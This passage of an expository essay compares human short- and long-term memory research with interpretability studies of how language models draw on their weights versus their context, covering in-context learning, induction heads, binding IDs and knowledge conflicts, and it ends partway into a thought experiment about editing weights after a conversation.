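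Izquierdo, Barros and Mello e Souza (1998), in *Mechanisms for memory types differ*, reported four treatments with this effect. Vianna, Izquierdo and colleagues (2000), in *Short- and Long-term memory*, describe the method. A rat received a mild electric shock when it stepped down onto a metal grid. The researchers infused a drug into its hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, and tested the rat 1.5 hours and 24 hours after the shock. A rat that remembered the shock would hesitate to step down again.

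A drug that stimulates certain dopamine receptors left rats with no memory of the shock at 1.5 hours but normal memory at 24 hours, and so did a drug that acts on serotonin receptors. Blocking an enzyme, protein kinase A, 22 or 45 minutes after the shock impaired only the early memory. When the researchers blocked it immediately or after 170 minutes, the rats had no memory of the shock the next day. Several other drugs abolished both the early and the next-day memory, so the two share some chemistry.

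However, psychologists who study human short-term memory usually mean memory that lasts a few seconds, and Vianna and colleagues explicitly distinguish their 1.5-hour memory from working memory. In *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus*, the early test came only 30 seconds after the shock. Rats with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, did badly on it but not on the 24-hour test.

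A defender of the unitary view could reply that the rats had a long-term record all along and were temporarily unable to retrieve it. The studies show that good performance soon after learning is not necessary for remembering later, but they are weaker evidence that the early memory is in a separate store.

### Removing an item from working memory

The patients and the rats had lost a whole kind of memory. Other researchers have asked healthy people to drop a single item from memory, which is closer to deleting one record.

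It can be hard to tell whether someone has dropped an item from memory, because a memory can survive when researchers find no trace of it in a brain scan. In one type of experiment, people see two items, such as two sets of moving dots, and a cue indicates which they should attend to. Halfway through a delay of about 16 seconds, a second cue tells them to stay with that item or switch to the other. In the studies Norris describes, a classifier could identify only the attended item from brain activity, yet people did well when tested on either item. Postle and Lewis-Peacock reported the same result.

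In those studies people still had a reason to keep the unattended item. Sasin, Morey and Nieuwenstein (2017), in *Forget Me if You Can*, instead had people memorize an object and told some of them to forget it. Everyone then searched for something else on a screen where a matching object might appear as a distraction. The match was less likely to catch people's attention if they had been trying to forget the object. This test is useful because people's behavior may reveal a memory even when nobody asks about it.

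According to *Interference control in working memory*, Ullrich Ecker, Klaus Oberauer and colleagues measured how long removal takes by adapting a task by Yoav Kessler and Nachshon Meiran. People remember three items, each in its own frame. One frame then turns red to show that its item is about to change, and the new item appears either 0.2 or 1.5 seconds later. Only the longer wait gives people time to remove the old item first, so researchers can compare how quickly people take in the new item after each wait. Removal takes up to about a second, according to *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings*, and the old item still affects what people do during that time.

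People also seem to have more than one way to remove a thought. In *Changes to information in working memory depend on distinct removal operations* (2020), Kim, Smolker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they replaced a thought with another, suppressed it, or cleared their minds altogether. The three strategies relied on different brain regions and differed in how well they prepared people to take in something new.

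Removing information from working memory may also affect long-term memory. Psychologists have studied a similar question in experiments on directed forgetting, in which they tell people to forget material they have just learned. In one version, people who are told to forget the first of two lists usually recall less of it later and more of the second. In another, a cue to remember or forget follows each item. Nickl and Bäuml (2023), in *To-be-forgotten information shows more relative forgetting...*, tested people up to a week afterward. At every interval, people remembered fewer of the items they had tried to forget, and they forgot those items faster.

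But people still remembered some of the items they had tried to forget. According to *Directed forgetting of pictures of everyday objects*, the leading explanation is that people stop rehearsing the items they are trying to forget and give their attention to the others. If so, trying to forget an item might only keep the person from strengthening the memory, without weakening it.

Dames, Popov and Oberauer (2026), in *Forget For Now, but Remember Later*, tested working memory and long-term memory together. People read lists of words, with each word followed by a cue to keep it in working memory or remove it. On a later test of long-term memory, they remembered the removed words less well than the kept ones, whether or not they had expected the test. Removal from working memory therefore affected long-term memory, though it could have done so by interrupting learning rather than erasing anything.

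In the last experiment, Dames and colleagues asked people to clear one set of words from working memory but remember them for the later test, and to keep another set in working memory but forget them in the long term. People could not do either selectively. They removed the first set of words from working memory less completely than in the earlier experiments, and still did not remember them better later.

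We might expect this if short-term and long-term memory are one system, but a person with two stores might also be unable to control them separately, since attending to a word could strengthen it in both. The instruction to keep a word only for the moment comes closest to deleting an agent's record mid-session. But the experimenters had to rely on people's own efforts to forget, because they couldn't remove the long-term record themselves and see whether the word stayed in mind.

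## The case that context activates what a language model already knows

When someone asks a language model for the capital of Mongolia, the answer comes from the model's weights, and the question only determines which part of its knowledge the model uses. A defender of the unitary view would say that most prompts work this way. On this view, the weights correspond to long-term memory, and the vectors the model computes as it reads correspond to the activated part of that memory.

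### How a name brings up stored facts

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". For each model, they used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. Besides attention, each layer of these models has a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately.

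A model chooses its next token by converting its final vector into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Geva and colleagues applied the same conversion to vectors from earlier layers to see what they represented. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper-middle layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it. When they converted the average of the subject's token vectors from before the first layer, that share was only about 4% in GPT-2.

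Most of these associations came from the early MLPs. When Geva and colleagues canceled the output of those MLPs at the subject's last token, the share of related words fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they canceled the attention steps there. Reading a name was therefore enough to make the model add stored attributes to the name's vector, which they call subject enrichment.

The model then has to pick one attribute. Information about the relation, such as "is owned by", reaches the last token of the sentence, and attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute from the enriched subject. Stopping the last token from attending to the subject in these layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The right answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's own vector, so extraction involves more than copying the top-ranked attribute.

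This resembles Cowan's account of hearing the word "piano", which activates many stored features whether or not the listener needs them. The conversion into tokens is only approximate, especially in the early layers, but the experiment that canceled the MLPs makes it hard to attribute the result to this imprecision alone. The model also computes its cached keys and values from these enriched vectors, so a session's KV cache can contain traces of knowledge that nobody typed. Clearing the cache would not remove the knowledge, because the model would add it again the next time it read the name.

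### Examples as evidence about the task

A prompt can also bring out a skill. In in-context learning, a user shows the model a few solved examples and then an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. The model might use the examples to work out which familiar task the user wants, rather than learn the task from them.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this second idea into a mathematical theory. They assume that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines what tends to follow what. To predict text well, a model must learn to infer the concept from what it has read so far. Its prediction is then an average over concepts:

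$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The first factor describes what output to expect if a particular concept is the right one, and the second is that concept's probability given the prompt.

Xie and colleagues use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has just two concepts for sentences like these. In one, a name usually precedes a nationality, and in the other an occupation. Before any examples, the model gives the nationality concept a probability of 0.2 and the occupation concept 0.8. The right nationality follows a name with probability 0.6 under the first concept and 0.1 under the second. After the sentence about Einstein, Bayes' rule gives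 the nationality concept a probability of

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.6.$$

Each further example multiplies the odds in its favor by six:

| Examples read | Probability of "nationality" | Probability of "occupation" | Probability of "Polish" after "Marie Curie was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
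| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.59 |

With two examples, the last column is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. No example mentions Poland, so the link between Curie and "Polish" has to come from the weights. The examples change only how much each concept counts. The probability of "Polish" can't exceed 0.6, the value the nationality concept gives by itself, however many examples the user adds.

Real prompts of this kind look odd compared with training text, since biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model's answer still approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more evidence about the concept than the odd format takes away. The proof also assumes that the training data included the right concept. In their experiments, small networks trained on artificial text could learn from examples in a prompt,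 and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training text.

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the approach to large models. But language models may not be strictly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which roughly means that a learner's current forecast should equal the average of its later ones. A Bayesian learner must have this property when the order of the examples carries no information. The formula may therefore be only a useful approximation of what the models compute.

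### Random labels

If examples only help a model identify the task, it might not matter much whether their answers are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3 with 175 billion weights. The prompts usually contained 16 examples, such as tweets labeled as hateful or not.

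The models usually did much better with correct examples than with none. When the researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones, accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned in training how inputs relate to labels, for instance that a favorable review goes with the word "positive", and did not need to learn this from the examples.

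Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. With the labels removed, the models performed about as poorly as with no examples, or worse. So the examples helped mainly by showing the model what kind of text to expect and what kind of answer to give.

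Min and colleagues concluded that these models did not learn new tasks from their prompts, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the examples. They also predicted that in-context learning might fail on any task whose input-label relation the model had not already captured in training. However, their averages don't show some large effects. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences.

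### Recognizing a task and learning one

Random labels show how well a model does when it can only recognize the task, but not whether it could learn a new one. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two abilities with three kinds of prompt. The first had correct labels, which allow both recognition and learning. The second had random labels, which allow only recognition. The third had no hints about the task and used arbitrary symbols as labels, so "positive" might become 1 and "negative" 0. The researchers drew a new assignment for each prompt because they had noticed models already associate 0 with "negative". A model could do well on the third kind only by learning the assignment from the examples.

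They tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets. Recognition hardly improved with model size or with more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples with random labels, beat chance by about 10 points. Learning improved with both model size and more examples. Small models mostly did worse with symbols than with random labels, but the largest did better with symbols once they had more than 16 examples. With 16, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models already did as well with symbols as with correct labels.

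This result limits what Min and colleagues' finding can support, because a large model can use a relation that exists only in its prompt. Most of their experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights and prompts with at most 16 examples, and Pan and colleagues found that random labels reduce performance more with larger models and more examples.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that even this learning may be an advanced form of recognition, because the models might map the patterns in the examples back to concepts from training. For instance, a model may have seen so many arbitrary codes in training that it recognizes "apply the code shown above" as a familiar task. The weights would then supply the general skill, but the code itself would still have to come from the prompt.

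### Few examples and many

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, extended the Bayesian account to explain when a model retrieves an old skill and when it learns a new one. In their theory, the tasks in the training data form clusters. Each task is a linear function, $y = w \cdot x$ plus some noise, and each cluster $m$ has a typical task $w_m$ and a probability $\pi_m$. Examples in the prompt change both, to $\tilde w_m$ and $\tilde\pi_m$, and the model's best prediction for a new input $x$ is

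$$\hat{y} = x \cdot \sum_m \tilde{\pi}_m \tilde{w}_m.$$

Changing the probabilities selects among familiar clusters, as in Xie and colleagues' account. Changing the typical tasks moves the clusters themselves toward whatever the examples show, which lets the model learn a task it has never met. In the simplest case, where every input is 1 and the $k$ examples have an average answer of $\bar y$,

$$\tilde{w}_m = \frac{w_m + k\delta\, \bar{y}}{1 + k\delta},$$

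where $\delta$ is small if the tasks within a cluster are very alike compared with the noise in the answers.

Suppose there are clusters around 1 and −1, the examples have an average answer of 0.5, and $\delta$ is 0.05. Two examples may be enough to make the cluster around −1 improbable, but they move the center of the other cluster only from 1 to 0.95. After 100 examples, it is at 0.58. As the number of examples grows, the model shifts from mostly retrieving a familiar task to mostly learning the task the examples show.

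Lin and Lee saw the same change in GPT-4 when they gave it examples of addition with a consistent alteration to the rule. They scored the answers both by ordinary addition and by the altered rule:

| Examples | Errors by ordinary addition | Errors by the altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

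One or two examples made GPT-4 more likely to add normally, even though those examples contained wrong sums. With eight examples, it usually followed the altered rule. Lin and Lee also repeated the random-label test with more than 32 examples, using newer models that could read longer prompts. This time, random labels clearly hurt performance, as their theory had predicted.

The theory also explains why a single example can make a model worse. In a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Lin and Lee suggest that a few examples can make a model retrieve the wrong skill. They gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by a similar question about a banana. The model answered the second question instead of translating it, saying in Korean that bananas are yellow.

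Real language tasks are far more complicated than linear functions, so the theory can't be used to predict how many examples a given model needs. The GPT-4 result is harder to explain under the unitary view, because after 16 examples the model mostly gave answers that contradicted a skill it had learned very well in training.

### Vectors that stand for a task

If a prompt selects a skill, the selection should leave a trace in the vectors the model computes. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found such a trace and moved it from one prompt to another.

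Each attention layer runs several computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Todd and colleagues gave models prompts with examples of a task, such as words and their opposites, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples to obscure the task, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average. If this made the correct answer more probable, the head presumably carried information about the task. In GPT-J, they added up the average outputs of the ten most influential of the 448 heads to get the function vector for that task.

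Adding this vector to a prompt with no examples often made the model perform the task. Across six tasks, including translating words and naming capitals, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the largest Llama 2 model's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could already answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. Roee Hendel and colleagues obtained similar results the same year with what they called task vectors.

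A function vector does not seem to contain the skill. It works when the researchers add it in the early or middle layers but loses most of its effect in the late ones, which suggests that later layers have to carry out the task. Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a reference in a computer program, which lets one part call a function defined in another. It is closer to a pointer than to a copy, in the terms Norris uses for human memory. A prompt that works in this way leaves something in the session that would be useless without the weights.

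### What newer models have changed

Several later studies confirm that recognition and learning are partly separate inside a model. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), Yang, Cho and Inoue looked for the attention heads behind each in Llama 3, Qwen and Yi models with up to 34 billion weights. When they disabled the 3% of heads most involved in recognition in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. When they instead disabled the 3% most involved in learning, the model still mostly gave valid labels but chose the wrong one more often, and its accuracy fell by about 30%.

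Yang and colleagues also built task vectors from each group of heads. In classification, vectors from the recognition heads restored the models' accuracy when the prompt contained no examples, while vectors from the learning heads worked better when the model had to write a film review with a given sentiment. Many recognition heads were also induction heads, which copy what followed earlier occurrences of a token, so selecting a known task seems to depend partly on copying from the prompt.

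Later work also supports function vectors, though the choice of attention heads may matter less than it first seemed. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads by how far their outputs departed from what an averaged model of attention predicts. For language tasks, only two of the ten heads matched those from Todd and colleagues' method, yet both sets yielded vectors that could transfer a task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that models represented a task differently when it was part of a broader context, which complicates the idea that one vector stands for one task.

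Later experiments weakened the claim that correct labels hardly matter. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated the label experiments on seven recent models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, some of which used no attention or combined it with another mechanism. On tasks that required understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech, accuracy depended strongly on how many labels were correct. When at most a quarter were correct, adding examples made the models perform worse. Function vectors helped with tasks such as naming a country's capital, where the answer was in the weights, but had much less effect on the passage tasks.

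It is less clear whether small models can learn to reverse the meaning of a familiar label. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, all seven models improved when the examples consistently swapped the labels and answers were scored against the swapped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses similar swaps, such as between "positive" and "negative", and concludes that small models can't flip their labels. Both could be right, because a model that starts by giving the ordinary answer to almost every question scores very badly under swapped labels, so it can improve a lot without ever following the swap consistently.

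How a model handles a conflict also depends on which examples it sees. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models with up to 40 billion weights. In one prompt, the examples gave the colors of an apple, a lime and a grape, and the model then had to give the color of a lime. Changing the lime's color in the example from green to gold made the model less certain of the task. In tests like this, smaller models tended to repeat the wrong label and larger ones to rely on what they knew.

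When the models did not recognize a task at all, they copied the label of the most similar example. If no example was similar, they tended to give the label of the first example. Knowledge in the weights thus explains their behavior well only when they recognize the task.

The two abilities can also compete during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, compared several models at successive points in training and found that recognition often improved while learning got worse, or the reverse. Larger models generally had less of this competition, and models with more of it generally ended up worse at in-context learning.

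Researchers in 2022 could reasonably suspect that examples in a prompt did little more than help a model recognize a familiar task. By 2025 they had good evidence that models also learn from the examples, and that this ability grows with model size and the number of examples. The leading models of 2026 are probably much larger than most of the models tested and can read much longer prompts, so they may depend even less on recognizing familiar tasks, though this is an extrapolation. Models of every size still draw on their weights for most of what they know.

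### An address the weights do not contain

The unitary view works best for skills and well-known facts. It explains how a model can answer a question about Mongolia when the prompt contains no facts about the country, and why a few badly labeled examples can still help.

The activation view explains much less about the woman at 12 Alder Road. The model's weights contain a lot of information about streets, couriers and bookcases, and her address activates some of it, but they don't contain the fact that she lives there. A defender could answer that the model recognizes a familiar task, such as filling in an order form with details from earlier in the conversation. That plausibly accounts for everything except the details themselves, such as her address.

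Xie and colleagues' formula allows for this because the prompt appears in it twice. In $p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$, the prompt helps select a concept such as "delivery order", whose form comes from the weights. In $p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})$, the output can also depend on the prompt directly, which is how "12 Alder Road", an address that only the context can supply, can get into the order.

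Deletion therefore has different effects in the two cases. An agent could delete every record that mentions Mongolia and clear its session, and still name the capital. If it did the same with the address, the model would have no stored fact to activate.

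## The case that a language model's context is a separate store

According to Norris, a short-term memory has to hold new material, keep several instances of the same type apart, and record bindings. He was writing about people, but a transformer has to do the same with its context. His requirements are easier to test in a transformer than in people because researchers can change the vectors it computes and see how its answers change.

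### New material and repeated tokens

Suppose a prompt contains the made-up words "dax wug fep dax", each a single token. A person asked to continue the series might say "wug", because "wug" followed "dax" the first time. Transformers often do the same. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a pair of attention heads in different layers.

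The head in the lower layer attends from each token to the one before it, and adds information about that earlier token to the current token's vector:

| Position | Token | What the lower head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dax | Nothing, because no token comes before it |
| 2 | wug | "Comes after dax" |
| 3 | fep | "Comes after wug" |
| 4 | dax | "Comes after fep" |

The head in the higher layer, called the induction head, computes a query at position 4 that matches keys containing "comes after dax". Only position 2 has one, so the head attends to "wug" and makes it more likely as the next token. This works only if the lower head has already added its information. Accordingly, Olsson's team found induction heads in simple models with two layers but not in models with one.

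The weights contain the general rule, which works for any two tokens, but nothing in them links "dax" to "wug". Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice, so that the tokens are familiar but their order is new. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and raises that token's probability. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) examines how training produces the rule. In the paper's simplified task, the training time needed grew with the square of the context's length. Once a model has learned the rule, it can use new associations from its input without any change to its weights.

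The KV cache also keeps repeated tokens separate. Both occurrences of "dax" begin with the same vocabulary entry, but each has its own position and its own keys and values. Norris's list 1, 3, 1 would likewise have three sets of keys and values, so the model would not need to record the order in how strongly it activates "1" and "3".

A repeated token can still be ambiguous. In "dax wug fep dax lim fep dax", the first "dax" is followed by "wug" and the second by "lim", so a head that matched only the current token would have two candidates. The definition also allows heads to match several recent tokens, and such a head would favor "lim" because it followed the earlier "fep dax".

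It is less certain how much of in-context learning depends on induction heads. The researchers studied 34 transformers and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced the benefit of a longer context. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. For example, induction heads formed at the point in training when the models suddenly became better at using context.

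The fact that "wug" followed "dax" is only in the context and in the vectors the model computed from it. A defender of the unitary view could answer that the rule is knowledge stored in the weights, but any store needs some mechanism for reading it.

### Which person goes with which country

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short passages about where people live. In one example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer which city Bob lives in, the model can recall from its weights that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the passage links Bob to Thailand. The model must therefore record that link in the vectors it computes while reading.

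Their hypothesis is that the model adds a label, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors for each person and country. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the labels for people and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the matching labels for countries, the passage becomes

$$\text{Alice} + b_1, \qquad \text{France} + c_1, \qquad \text{Bob} + b_2, \qquad \text{Thailand} + c_2.$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

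The researchers tested this mainly on a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights. In one test, they replaced the vectors for "France" at every layer with those the model had produced for a country in another passage. The model then linked Alice to the new country and still linked Bob to Thailand. In another test, they changed the position information so that the two names seemed to have traded places. The answers hardly changed, so the labels were not simply positions in the text.

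They also changed the labels directly. By averaging over 500 samples, they estimated the difference between the vectors of the second country and those of the first, which should be about $c_2 - c_1$. They added this difference to the first country's vectors and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the labels. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original passage:

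| Change to the vectors | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' labels swapped | 0% | 3% |
| People's labels swapped | 0% | 1% |
| Both pairs of labels swapped | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size added to the countries instead | 98% | 100% |

Swapping one pair of labels made the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both pairs restored the right answers, as the hypothesis predicts.

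This is hard to explain by activation alone. The passage mentions both countries, and swapping the labels removes neither. The swap changes only the record of who goes with which country.

The labels seem fairly general, like the variables Norris proposed for human memory. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels in passages about three people with labels from passages about colored shapes. The model answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 88% using labels from other passages about people and about 33% by chance. The labels also worked more reliably in larger models. However, they found one question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism. They also held the vectors of later tokens fixed when they changed those of earlier tokens, so the results show more about how a model uses stored vectors than about how it builds them.

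Longer lists require more than one mechanism. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. In their main example, a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and is then asked what Tim loves. Before it answers, the researchers replace the vector at the end of the question with one from a different passage, where Ann came second in the list and the answer to the question about her was "pie".

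The model's new answer shows what the transplanted vector contained. "Jam" would mean it contained a position, since Joe is second in the original list. "Ale" would mean it contained the name Ann, and "pie" a pointer to that word. The researchers found evidence of all three. In lists of 20 items, position mostly determined the answer at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the models' behavior in the middle. A combination of the three mechanisms predicted the models' probabilities for the next word with 95% agreement.

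The pointer works only if the word "pie" is in the current context. It resembles Norris's pointers into a specialized store because it points to something in the context rather than in the weights.

### When the context contradicts the weights

A prompt can also contradict what a model learned in training. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts. For example, they told models that the capital of Poland was London, then asked for Poland's capital. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights gave the city from the prompt 26% of the time and the real capital 43% of the time.

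Models were more likely to give the real capital when the country was common in the training data, and less likely to accept a wrong city when that city was common. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion weights tested, also relied more on what they had learned in training. Pan and colleagues found that larger models are better at learning arbitrary labels from a prompt. The two findings are compatible because those labels did not have to replace a well-known fact.

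Yu and colleagues could change how much the model relied on its prompt rather than its weights by adjusting a single attention head. When they multiplied the head's output by −0.7, the 1.4-billion-weight model gave the city from the prompt 86% of the time and the real capital 4%. Making the model rely more on its weights was harder. The head seemed to specialize in geography, and the adjustment did not work on a broader set of facts.

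*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 followed the false statement in 96% of 10,000 cases. In its early layers, the true answer was most visible in the vectors for the subject, "iPhone", and the false one in the vectors for "Google". The model thus had traces of both answers in different places before it produced one.

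The heads that favored the real answer attended to the false answer and made it less likely, but did little to promote the real one. Ortu's team multiplied two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values by five, which raised the share of real answers from 4% to 50%. Changing three values in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights raised that share from 30% to 50%.

A later paper, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reproduced the main effect but changed its interpretation. It also tested prompts that stated the correct fact. Strengthening the same heads tenfold on these prompts made both models worse, with fewer than 70% of their answers correct. The heads apparently suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject also revealed the answer, as "Apple A5" would in a question about who makes it. With the heads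 strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the real answer in 71% of these cases but only 23% of the others.

In a separate replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that even without the false statement, GPT-2's first choice was the real answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. After they corrected the dataset, most of the original findings held. But they did not find the real answer concentrated at the subject in Pythia, and the heads in a newer Llama model were much less specialized.

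In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models with 47,299 prompts and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models again relied more on their weights overall. The effect of a country's frequency appeared in 17 models but not in the largest, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights. Some small models had no stored fact to compete with the prompt. GPT-2, for example, could not name any of the book authors even without a false statement in the prompt, so the fact that it followed the context on those questions is weak evidence of how it resolves conflicts.

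Small changes to the prompt often mattered more than the choice of model. In a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, reliance on memory differed by up to 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". A longer passage supporting the false claim made every model more likely to use it in its answer. Inserting unrelated text about plant cells before the question raised one Pythia model's use of the false answer from 29% to 93%, but often had the opposite effect in newer models. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that a model does not consistently favor either memory or context.

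These conflicts are weaker evidence for a separate store than they may seem. Most of the prompts mention only one wrong answer, so a model could say "London" because that word was recently active, without storing the claim that London is Poland's capital. Attention heads that copy recent words would have the same effect. The passages about Alice and Bob are better evidence, because recent activation of the country names isn't enough to match each person to a country.

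### Context heads and memory heads

If the context is a separate store, we might expect some attention heads to read from it and others to retrieve facts from the weights. Earlier researchers divided heads this way, into "context heads" and "memory heads". *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) shows that the division depends on the prompt.

Researchers switched off attention heads in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights while it answered questions about capitals. Some prompts stated the wrong capital in a single sentence, and others supported it with a whole paragraph. Of the four "context heads" with the largest effects in the single-sentence prompts, two acted as "memory heads" in the paragraph prompts. Switching off one of those two raised the probability of the context's answer by 0.13 with a sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with a paragraph.

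Adjusting several heads at once also had unpredictable results. With a misleading paragraph, the probability of the real capital rose from 0.03 to 0.24 when the researchers adjusted the three most useful heads, but only to 0.14 when they adjusted ten. A head's output depends on the vectors it receives from earlier layers, so adjusting one head changes the input to heads in later layers.

Li and colleagues also analyzed a simplified model with two layers and one head in each. The upper head can both copy from the context and recall a stored fact. Let $C_1$ be how strongly it attends to the token it should copy, and $C_3$ how strongly it then promotes that token. Let $C_2$ and $C_4$ be the corresponding strengths for the subject of a stored fact and the answer to it. The model gives the stored answer if

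$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3,$$

and otherwise the answer from the context. The exponentials are there because attention exponentiates the match between a query and a key. If someone removes the lower head, the upper one can no longer find the token to copy and recalls the stored fact instead.

Misleading context can override a fact in a model's weights without erasing it. Across six kinds of fact, misleading paragraphs reduced Gemma's correct answers to 0.2%. The researchers then ran the model twice on each prompt, saving the outputs of selected attention heads in the first run and adding scaled versions of them in the second. This raised accuracy to 73%.

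Other researchers have also failed to find a fixed set of heads for reading the context. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, had models repeat information hidden in a long text. At each step, a Llama model with 8 billion weights used about 13 of its 1,024 heads to copy the next token, but over the whole task it used 238 different ones. Switching off the heads in use at a given step did much more damage than switching off the same number of the heads that were usually most important.

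Models also use context to select facts from their weights. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) started with a one-layer transformer whose MLP already stored facts. They trained the transformer to infer a relation, such as place of birth, from two examples and then recall the right fact about a new person. Unlike an induction head, it learned to attend equally to the two tokens within each example but unequally to the two examples.

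The evidence for separate contents is therefore much stronger than the evidence for separate machinery. Patients such as J.B. support a division between two stores in people, but switching off heads in a transformer gives less support for one, because the same head may do both jobs.

### Editing the weights after the model has read a passage

The capital of Mongolia is a harder case for the separate-store view than an address, because the model already has it in its weights. The following thought experiment is based on how transformers work, not on a reported result.

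Suppose a model reads a conversation about Mongolia and the software keeps the KV cache. A developer then edits the weights so that the model no longer associates Mongolia with Ulaanbaatar. The conversation continues from the old cache, and the user asks, "What is its capital?"

The edited weights compute the vectors for the new question, but the cached vectors stay as they were. When a new token $t$ attends to the conversation, the output of an attention head is

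$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{i\ \text{cached}} w_{ti}\, v_i^{\text{old}} + \sum_{j\ \text{new}} w_{tj}\, v_j^{\text{new}}.$$

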